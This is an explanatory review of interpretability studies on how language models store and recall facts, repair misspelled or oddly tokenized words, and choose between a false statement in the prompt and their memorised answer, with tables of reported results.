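Meng and colleagues tested GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended the tests to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further. The researchers used a sample of only 100 prompts that the models completed correctly.

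In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the subject's last token generally had the largest effect, as the standard picture predicts. In the Qwen-based models, restoring early attention layers had a large effect too. But severing gave a different result. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared when the researchers severed the layers in which that effect was most concentrated:

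| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen, 1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the alternative routes information can take. If one attention layer stays corrupted, the same information can still arrive through another, so severing attention layers underestimates their importance. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, and severing it interrupts the process more directly.

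Choe and colleagues set the attention or MLP output at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. Like Geva and colleagues, they then counted how many of the top 50 tokens matched Wikipedia text about the subject, but they also accepted words with a similar meaning. Zeroing early MLP outputs lowered this count substantially in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, while zeroing early attention outputs did so in the Qwen-based models. They conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers.

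This shows that early attention is necessary, but not that it stores the facts. It may only combine the tokens of a name, as it does in Pythia, so that the MLP layers can use the subject. That would also explain why severing the MLP layers removed 84% of the effect. However, early attention still stood out in Qwen when the researchers repeated the restoration test with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Combining tokens therefore can't be the whole explanation, but early attention might prepare the subject's vector in some other way.

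Results vary within model families too. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and blocking it caused a clear drop in Llama-3.2-3B. One of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

### How many heads recall depends on

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found an even sharper contrast between Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The study removed attention heads one at a time, always choosing the head whose loss did the most damage, until a model's accuracy on known facts had fallen by 80%. This took between 50 and 135 removals in the three Pythia models, tested on 84 facts that all of them knew. It took only one in the three Qwen models, tested on 230 facts that all of them knew, although the paper gives both one and eight for the smallest.

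Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share keys and values, so one ablation can disable several heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads and two sets of keys and values per layer, so removing one set affects half of the layer's heads. Removing one set in the first layer reduced accuracy to 1.7%. An ablation in Pythia affects one head, which makes the counts hard to compare.

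Grouped-query attention can't be the only reason Qwen differs, because the Llama models that Choe and colleagues tested also use it. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in their training data and tokenizers, and that separating these causes would require comparing models that differ only in whether their attention heads share keys and values.

The first layer also seems to do more than recall facts. In the two larger Qwen models, it contained the most important head for completing "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". That answer is in the prompt, so finding it doesn't require a stored fact. A head that is necessary for both tasks may process the input in some basic way instead of storing facts.

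Even within one model, concentration depends on which facts are tested. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on the 84 shared facts, which were relatively easy, but only four on the larger set of 357 facts that it knew.

### Facts in the embeddings

A part of the network can be essential for recall without storing any facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* with a one-layer transformer trained on invented facts. The model had to learn up to 16 relations for each of 4,096 subjects, with the attributes assigned at random.

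In their account, the subject's embedding already contains all its attributes. A person's embedding might be a sum of vectors that represent "London", "physicist" and "English":

$$e_s = \sum_{r=1}^{R} M_r\, a_{g_r(s)}$$

Here $g_r(s)$ is the attribute of subject $s$ for relation $r$, $a$ is that attribute's vector, and $M_r$ places the vector in a part of the embedding reserved for the relation. If the prompt is about the person's occupation, the MLP layer lets through "physicist" and suppresses the other attributes.

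Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the embedding size needed for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations grows only in proportion to $R \log N$, so doubling the number of subjects adds a fixed number of dimensions. Their trained models followed this rule. When they froze the subject embeddings at random values and kept the MLP layer small, the required embedding size grew roughly in proportion to $N$, because the rest of the network then had to store the facts. Even with trained embeddings, total storage grows with the number of subjects, since each new subject adds its own embedding.

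For a causal test, the researchers froze a trained model, invented facts and computed subject embeddings that encoded them. The unchanged MLP layer extracted many of these facts correctly, so it had learned to select attributes rather than memorise them. Removing the layer would still destroy recall. The researchers also prove that attention heads can select attributes without an MLP layer.

This kind of storage also leads to characteristic mistakes, even on clean input, because the stored attributes overlap. When the embeddings were too small, 78% to 84% of wrong answers were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as a birthplace instead of an occupation. Random guessing would produce such an answer 0.37% of the time.

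For ordinary language models, the evidence is only correlational. In three models, a linear probe on the subject's vector ranked the first token of the right answer above every other token in the vocabulary for 53% to 55% of known facts. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14% to 18% of the time. The signal was strongest about three quarters of the way through the network, so these models seem to build much of this structure in their layers rather than keep it in the token embeddings.

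### Changes during training

Heads that help recall a fact at one stage of training may not do so later. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced which components contributed to OLMo-7B's answers at 40 points during training and in the finished model. They classified each component by whether it contributed to text in general, to subjects and answers, to answers for one relation, or only to the answer for one fact.

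The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads with a general role kept that role from one checkpoint to the next 95% of the time, but heads specific to one fact kept theirs only 48% of the time. The model answered most of the location questions correctly early on, so it could apparently keep recalling facts while the heads involved changed.

MLP layers changed roles less than attention heads did, which fits the idea that the heads change while the store they read from stays stable. But the comparison favours MLP layers, because each of the 32 layers counted as one component, and a unit that large will contribute to almost everything. The researchers also used different thresholds, 0.9 for MLP layers and 0.1 for heads. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap between the fact-specific heads at the last checkpoint and those in the finished model was only 0.2,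 but that checkpoint came less than a third of the way through training.

### Removing heads and memorised text

Models can also reproduce passages of their training text word for word. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) studied this in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 16, 32 or 50 tokens, reproduced the same number of following tokens exactly. The researchers then searched for heads they could remove without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text, and removed them.

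Removing attention heads reduced the number of reproduced passages by 44% to 94%. In GPT-2 XL, removing 729 of 1,200 heads reduced the number of the shortest passages reproduced from 5,590 to 315. The model's predictions improved slightly on the benchmark that had guided the selection of heads.

The result doesn't show that the removed heads stored the passages, because removing the same number of random heads often suppressed about as much memorised text, although it badly damaged ordinary predictions. Even slight damage can also prevent exact reproduction. If the damage gave each token an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the model would reproduce only about 22% of 50-token passages exactly, since $0.97^{50} \approx 0.22$.

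Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro propose that many heads together push the model towards the memorised continuation. Before the pruning, heads put nearly all their attention weight on one position more often in memorised text than in other text, and the model's top token outscored the alternatives by a much larger margin in memorised text. Both differences shrank after the pruning. They call this evidence correlational because they didn't test whether the concentrated attention causes the larger margin. They also didn't examine the MLP layers, which may also store the passages.

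### What "stored" can mean

Suppose two components have strengths of 2 and 3, which multiply to add 6 to the logit of "Seattle". Setting either to zero removes the whole contribution, so ablation makes each look like the place where the fact is stored. Doubling either raises the contribution to 12, so editing works at both. Neither test can assign the 6 to one component, because it is the product of both. A similar problem arises when an attention head extracts what an MLP layer has written.

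Storage is easier to define for the network as a whole, though total capacity doesn't show where any particular fact is stored. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found in controlled experiments that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

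Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, offers a way to describe how individual weights store facts. A weight that connects the direction for "Michael Jordan" to the one for "basketball player" gives the model a standing disposition to recall that fact, even while it processes unrelated text. A weight can also store a false association. Most such weights are probably in MLP layers, which have about twice as many parameters as attention layers.

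A disposition still depends on the rest of the network. The weight for Michael Jordan has no effect unless other components detect the name, and its output cannot affect the answer unless attention carries it to the last position. Saying that this weight stores the fact is therefore a claim about what would happen if the weight changed while everything else stayed the same. The claim is strongest if the change alters the answer however the question is worded, leaves other facts intact and is hard to undo. By that standard, the lookup layers that Guo and colleagues edited are better candidates for where an athlete's sport is stored than the components that causal tracing selected.

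## What happens when words in the input are misspelled or corrupted?

In their early layers, models combine the pieces of a word into a single vector and undo much of the damage from a typo. But the repair is incomplete, and even GPT-5.4 answers noticeably more questions wrongly when one word in ten has a typo.

### Two paths through an attention head

Before $W_O$, a head's output is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i v_i$. If a disturbance changes the weights by $\Delta w_i$ and the values by $\Delta v_i$, the output changes by

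$$\Delta o = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta v_i + \sum_i \Delta w_i\, v_i + \sum_i \Delta w_i\,\Delta v_i$$

When the changes are small, the last sum contains only products of small numbers and is negligible. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* for pruned networks, which have had some weights or layers removed to save computation. They call the first sum the value path and the second the weight path. The algebra doesn't depend on what caused the changes, so it also applies to a typo in the input.

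The head in the background example has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 1, 0 and 0, so its output is 0.7. If a disturbance halves the first value, the value path contributes a change of 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35, and the output falls to 0.35.

If it instead raises the second score by 1, the weights become about 0.52, 0.40 and 0.07. The output falls to 0.52, although the first value is unchanged. For small changes in the scores $s_i$, the softmax gives

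$$\Delta w_i \approx w_i\Big(\Delta s_i - \sum_j w_j\,\Delta s_j\Big)$$

By this estimate, the first weight falls by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the output is 0.56. The estimate is slightly off because a change of 1 in a score is large.

With both disturbances at once, the output is 0.26. The two paths alone would give about 0.17. The other 0.09 comes from the third sum, because the head now attends less to the position with the damaged value.

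The changes in the weights always sum to zero, so the weight path has no effect if all the values are the same. It matters most when attention moves between positions with very different content.

A typo often also adds tokens, which take some of the attention weight. If the example head gets a fourth position with a score of 0 and a value of 0, the first weight and the output both drop to 0.64.

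### How models put split words back together

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one extra letter turns "young" into "youneg". The correct word is a single token, but the misspelling becomes two, "you" and "neg". The model has to process a word that is split as well as one that contains an extra letter.

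Researchers can study the effect of splitting a word without misspelling it by dividing correctly spelled words into pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words such as "cats" into pieces like "ca" and "ts" and gave them to Llama 2-7B after 100 tokens of ordinary text. At each layer, they checked which word's embedding best matched the vector at the last piece. By layer 15, the best match was the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they instead introduced typos by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter, the figure was only about 40%.

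Attention seems to gather the pieces of a word first, as it does with athletes' names in Pythia. In the first few layers, the last piece of a word attends more strongly to the piece before it than a whole word does to the token before it. This attention falls by up to 90% in later layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a basis for the early attention in the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer, which favour tokens that are both related and close together.

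MLP layers then supply the word. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with prompts about the capitals of countries. Llama 2-7B answered 95% of them correctly when the country's name was intact and 88% when it was split in two. Switching off the few MLP updates that contained the country's name lowered accuracy on the split names to 41%, while switching off the same number of random updates lowered it to 74%.

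Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps with pairs of split words. Llama 2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but not "error" from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same piece, so any difference must come from the first piece, through attention. The researchers copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one. Across thousands of such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap in how closely the final vector matched that of the intact word from the successful run.

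For pairs of words with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention thus brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the last piece. Attention and the MLP layer had these roles in all twelve models tested.

The attention signal depended almost entirely on the values at the first piece. Copying the queries, keys or attention patterns had almost no effect, so the values carried the difference between success and failure in this experiment. However, the experiment used only correctly spelled words that normally form one token, and real typos may also disturb the attention weights.

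Where a word is split matters too. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model processes it almost like the intact word and predicts continuations such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, splitting the entire input into single characters. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell by only 2.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, but by 24.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers then blocked attention between characters of the same word. Accuracy fell substantially when they blocked it from the early layers onwards, and much less when they blocked it only in later layers. Blocking it in the first five layers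 also left fewer of the original words recognisable in the model's vectors.

### Mistakes that were never in the text

Most chat models still work well when correctly spelled text is split into tokens in an unusual way. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks with words split into tokens at random. On average, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 88% and OLMo-2-7B 73%.

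The models apparently treat oddly split words as misspellings. Llama-3.1-8B could repeat an oddly split word correctly 92% of the time. But when given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word that was oddly split, it did little better than chance at picking the misspelled one.

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, also imitate these perceived spelling mistakes. When a correctly spelled request for a recipe was split into characters, one base model began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear".

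Training on instructions and responses largely stops a model from copying the style of the user's text, provided that the format separates instructions from responses. Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model with and without the markers that separate the user's turn from the answer. With the markers, 79% of the words in its answers were on a list of common English words, compared with 7% without them. The model can still attend to the user's text when the markers are present, so it must have learned to use that text without copying its style.

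Models also become less sensitive to typos and odd splits during their initial training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured how far each kind of disturbance moved the vector at the last token of a programming prompt. In OLMo-2-7B, the shift shrank over the course of training but did not disappear. When measured after the final normalisation step, however, the shift grew over training, so part of the reduction in earlier layers may only reflect a change in the length of the vectors.

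### Typo neurons and typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that repair typos. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word it defines, in this case "cygnet". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, so accuracy on clean inputs was 100%. They inserted a random letter or digit into the word that mattered most for the answer. After one typo, accuracy was 86% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion.

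A component might respond to the extra tokens rather than to the typo, so the researchers added a control. They split the correct word into as many pieces as the misspelled one, for example "y" and "oung" to match "you" and "neg". They then searched for neurons, the units inside MLP layers, that were more active for the typo than for either the intact or the split version of the correct word. They classed the top 0.5% as typo neurons.

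For attention heads, they measured how concentrated the attention weights were and selected the 1.5% of heads in which typos changed this the most. The largest changes were towards broader attention, so these typo heads spread their reading over more of the context instead of focusing on particular tokens. The table shows the accuracy of the Gemma 2 models after ablation:

| Switched off | 2B, clean | 2B, typo | 9B, clean | 9B, typo | 27B, clean | 27B, typo |
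|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Random neurons | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Typo neurons | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Random heads | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Typo heads | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Switching off the typo neurons did more harm than switching off random ones, but it harmed clean inputs at least as much as misspelled ones. In the smallest model, accuracy fell by 16 points on clean inputs and 13 on inputs with a typo. The neurons are therefore not specific to typos, and Tsuji and colleagues suggest they also process grammar or word structure.

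The evidence for typo heads is weaker. In the two larger Gemma models, removing random heads did more damage than removing typo heads. Each experiment ran only once, so a single important head in the random selection could have caused the greater damage. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing typo heads did more damage. Accuracy on clean inputs fell to 0.46 without them and to 0.97 without random heads.

The selection method also can't distinguish heads that repair typos from heads that typos disrupt. One typo head in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma normally detects sentence boundaries, and the typo interfered with that function. Broader attention could mean that a head is using context to recover the intended word, or that it no longer detects the tokens it usually attends to.

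### How much accuracy typos cost

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put typos into 10% of the words in four benchmarks, which cover reading comprehension, everyday physics, text continuation and school mathematics. Each typo either replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. These are some of the average accuracies:

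| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Typos reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy more with written reasoning on than with it off. Adding filler such as "um" had little effect. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean text, 84.0% with filler and 56.9% with swapped letters.

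Performance fell most on mathematics, where Zhu and colleagues found that most failures involved numbers. A model can often infer a misspelled word from its context, but a problem rarely states the same number twice. If a swap turned 48 into 84, the model would usually have no way to recover the original number.

They argue that typos do damage mainly by splitting words into unusual tokens, but their direct test is not convincing. On 500 mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2% with neutral padding, 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos and 68.2% with swapped letters, although all three conditions had the same number of tokens. A separate statistical analysis does link splitting to wrong answers. But in their main experiment, typos in a tenth of the words lowered the model's score on this benchmark by 18 to 28 points, while Zheng and colleagues found that splitting the whole prompt into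 characters lowered it by 16. The two studies used different setups, but the comparison suggests that wrong characters do harm beyond the splitting.

Other recent tests also found losses, though their size varies widely:

- *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on identifying what a user wants. Typos did more harm than missing punctuation, missing capitals or swapped words. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, but typos cost it almost nine times as much accuracy as they cost Qwen2.5-7B.
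- *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors in the individual letters of Korean syllables lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did, including in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.
- In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), typos lowered the accuracy of all three models tested on legal questions, by amounts uneven enough that they might change the models' ranking. GPT-4.1 nano began several answers with "Likely a typo", so noticing a typo doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

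Larger models are often more robust to typos than smaller ones from the same family, as in the Gemma 2 results. Across families, however, *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relationship between size and robustness, and on one benchmark the small Gemma-2-2B scored slightly higher with typos than without.

### Repairing the attention pattern alone

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much attention weight the damaged tokens receive, and found that it was often more than their share of the prompt. When 30% of the words had swapped letters, the damaged tokens received 53% of the weight in Qwen3.5-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers call this attention diversion.

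The amount of attention diverted to damaged tokens does not explain the loss of accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, damaged tokens attracted less attention in mathematics problems than in reading questions, but accuracy fell much further in mathematics. Reducing attention to unusual tokens made results worse, by up to 31 points in mathematics. The model apparently has to attend to the fragments to identify the original word.

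Another experiment comes close to testing the value path and the weight path separately. The researchers gave models mathematics problems with typos (neighbouring keys or swapped letters) in 10% of the words, and restored the attention scores from the clean run, the clean token embeddings, or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy returned. A negative number means accuracy fell further.

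| Restored | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Embeddings only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Each condition had only 100 problems, so many of these figures are uncertain, especially those for Qwen, which had lost only 14 points to begin with. The harm from restoring attention alone was statistically clear in every model except Mistral, and the benefit of restoring both was clear in every model except Qwen.

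Restoring the correct attention can make the example head's output worse. Suppose a typo changes the first value from 1 to −1 and lowers the first weight from 0.7 to 0.52. The output is then −0.52. Restoring the weight to 0.7 changes the output to −0.7, further from the correct 0.7, because the damaged value now gets more weight. The error through the weight path had partly offset the error through the value path.

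However, the intervention itself may have caused some of the harm. Typos add tokens that have no counterpart in the clean run, so the researchers could only match positions in the two texts approximately. A model given both the clean embeddings and the clean attention scores should behave almost as it does on clean text, but Llama, Mistral and Gemma recovered only 45% to 71% of their losses.

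## When the prompt states a falsehood, does the model repeat it?

Given the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", a model can use attention to copy "London" from the first sentence, or it can recall "Warsaw" from its weights. Which answer it gives depends on the model, and often even more on how the question is worded.

### Copying against recall

The prompt comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The paper's 62,992 prompts of this kind pair 248 countries with the capitals of other countries. Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital 26% of the time and the true one 43%. It gave the true capital more often for countries that are common in the training data, and the false capital less often when that city was also common in the data, as Beijing is.

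To find out which attention heads favour which answer, the researchers compared what each head adds to the two logits at the last position:

$$\Delta_h = (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}) \cdot o_h$$

Here $o_h$ is the head's output and $u$ is the unembedding vector of each city. A positive result means the head favours copying, and a negative result means it favours recall. Using 200 prompts, they chose one "memory head" and one "in-context head" in Pythia-1.4B, then multiplied each head's value vectors by a number $\alpha$.

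In an invented example, "Warsaw" has a logit of 10, including 3 from the memory head, and "London" has a logit of 8. Setting $\alpha = 0$ ablates the head, so "Warsaw" falls to 7, below "London". With $\alpha = -0.7$, the head subtracts 2.1 instead of adding 3, and "Warsaw" falls to 4.9.

The best value, −0.7, raised the share of false capitals from 26% to 86% on the full set of prompts and lowered the share of true ones from 43% to 4%. Raising the share of true capitals was much harder. Strengthening the memory head increased it only to about 50%, perhaps because MLP layers also contribute to recall.

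A head with a negative $\alpha$ pushes against the answer it normally supports, so the experiment shows that one head can block recall, but not that this head normally decides the outcome. The head's OV circuit mainly promotes words related to geography, so it isn't a general head for truth either. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a dataset with facts from many fields, the model gave fewer true answers, fewer copied ones, and more that were neither.

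### Copy suppression

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its last word, instead of asking a question. The Polish version would be "Redefine: The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". The repetition gives induction heads a pattern to continue. GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts, and Pythia-6.9B in about 70%.

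The heads that promote the false answer attend to the false word. The two heads in GPT-2 that most favour the true answer, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, also attend to it. They favour the true answer by lowering the logit of the false one, "London", rather than by raising that of the true one, "Warsaw". Multiplying the attention weight of these two heads on the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%.

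These heads might seem to defend facts against false statements. However, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already found a simpler explanation for the first of them:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that also occurs earlier in the text, such as "London".
2. The head's query reflects this prediction, so the head attends to the earlier "London".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

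None of these steps depends on whether the sentence about London is true. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. It makes the model less overconfident when other heads copy too readily. It also helps explain why ablating a copying head can do little damage. The suppressing head then has less to suppress, which offsets part of the loss.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the two explanations by making the first sentence true, as in "Redefine: The capital of Poland is Warsaw. The capital of Poland is". When they multiplied the heads' attention weights by five, GPT-2's share of true answers fell below 90%, and when they multiplied them by ten, it fell below 70%. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten times, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". Strengthening the heads should not have this effect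 if they only oppose falsehoods, so they suppress copying in general, including copying of true statements.

Suppressing "London" doesn't by itself produce "Warsaw", so some other part of the model has to supply the true answer. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was in the subject's name, as in a question about who makes the Nintendo DS Lite. With the attention weights at ten times their normal size, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but 23% of the others. For 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one.

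Rewording the prompt can work as well as strengthening the two heads. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, 2025) replaced the repeated sentence with a question. GPT-2 then gave the true answer about 50% of the time, compared with 5% for repeated sentences, although the two sets of prompts were not identical. Strengthening the heads without rewording the prompt gave 46%.

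Doing both cut false answers from 2,171 to 175 but raised true answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. About 1,400 answers were now neither, as we would expect from copy suppression on prompts where the model has no strong alternative.

Dotsinski and colleagues also tried other words at the start of the prompt. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" lowered GPT-2's share of true answers from 5.0% to 3.4%. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, they found no small group of heads with a comparable effect. Changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

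### Heads that switch roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, question whether heads can be sorted into memory heads and context heads. They found that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of changing several heads don't simply add up. They call this a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that the same component can contribute to both.

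Suppose an attention head copies whatever it attends to, and gives a weight of 0.5 to "London" and 0.4 to a position that already contains information about Warsaw. If both values are equally strong, the head favours "London". A small change in wording that swaps the two weights would make it favour "Warsaw", even though the head's parameters stay the same.

Campregher and colleagues found two heads in Pythia-6.9B that favoured the false answer for some kinds of fact and the true answer for others. Their average effect across all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss them. A head that looks important for questions about capitals may also have a different effect on questions about companies.

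### The same conflict in 31 models

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capitals experiment with 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They also tested five other relations, such as a book's author or an athlete's sport.

Larger models relied more on memory. The rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memorised answers was 0.53 overall. It was about 0.8 for athletes' sports, book authors, and company founders and headquarters, but 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages.

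Some of this reflects which facts the models can recall, rather than whether they follow the prompt. Several small models couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even without a false statement in the prompt. Most models could give the capitals and official languages, and those relations have the weakest correlations. The figures near 0.8 therefore probably overstate how much size affects whether a model gives the recalled answer or the prompt's when both are available.

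Post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant, had no consistent effect on the share of memorised answers. On average, it lowered that share by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 in the instruction-following version. These tests used plain text without the usual chat markers and limited answers to ten tokens, so the models may behave differently in normal use.

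The wording of the question had the largest effect. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B favoured the true capital over the false one, with Poland as the example:

| Text after "The capital of Poland is London." | True capital |
|---|---|
| "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" | 0% |
| "The capital of Poland is" | 71% |
| "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | 95% |

The 95-point difference was the largest in the study. Qwen3-32B changed almost as much, from 2.1% to 95.2%, while the GPT-2 models never changed by more than about 16 points.

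Induction heads alone can't easily explain the first two rows. If they were the only cause, repeating the sentence word for word should lead to the most copying, as it did in GPT-2. In Qwen3-14B, the question led to more copying than the repeated sentence. Newer models may have learned from reading exercises that the answer to a question marked "Q:" is usually in the text above it, but Fouilhé and colleagues did not establish which features of the wording matter.

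Text that has nothing to do with capitals can also change the answer. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 39 points in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3. A fluent passage that supported the false statement increased copying in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

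A model can copy a word without using the meaning of the sentence around it. When the prompt said that the capital was *not* London, the smallest Pythia model still favoured "London" about as often as without the negation. In Pythia-12B, the negation lowered the share of false answers by 42 percentage points.

### What newer assistants do

Earlier studies disagreed about how readily models accept a document that contradicts their memory. In one, models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that research on the question has mixed up three situations, each with a different main influence:

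- The prompt contains only a statement and a question, as in the Polish example. What matters most is how convincing the statement is.
- The model has already given its own answer when it sees the contradicting statement. What matters most is how well the model knows the fact.
- The user tells the model which source to use. This instruction matters most.

The experiments used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Wikipedia page views served as a measure of how well known each subject was. The table shows how often five models repeated a false statement about the best-known third of the subjects:

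| Model | Statement and question only | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 39.4% |

The last column is based on only 33 questions. For the most obscure subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 gave up their own answer about 95% of the time. When told to use only the document, all five models repeated the false statement almost every time.

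The high figures include many cases where the false statement replaced an answer that was already wrong, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the 450 questions correctly without the statement.

The second column is also hard to interpret, because the model can keep its earlier answer by copying it from the text, without recalling the fact again. But having the answer in the text isn't enough to make the model keep it. When the user wrote "You said" followed by GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model still repeated the false statement 98.2% of the time across all the questions. The rate fell to 84.0% when the answer appeared as the model's own turn. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the structure of the conversation, but the second version also included the words "New source disagrees", which may have made the model more careful.

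The claim about convincing statements has less support, because it rests on a comparison of earlier studies. The new experiments used only one kind of statement, a short, confident sentence.

### Names and pictures

A false statement can also interfere with recall. In the prompt about Poland, the second "Poland" comes after "London", so attention at that position can bring in information from the false sentence while the MLP layers are still adding facts about Poland learned in training.

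Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied this process in seven models that accept text and images. Each prompt contained a false statement in text, followed by a question about a person, building or artwork that was either named or pictured. They used only facts the model could recall without the false statement.

Models generally gave the memorised answer more often when given a picture of the subject than when given its name. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised answer 2% of the time when given the name and 83% of the time when given a picture. The gap was smaller or absent for some other kinds of fact, such as birth years, and Gemma-3-27B showed little difference for any of them.

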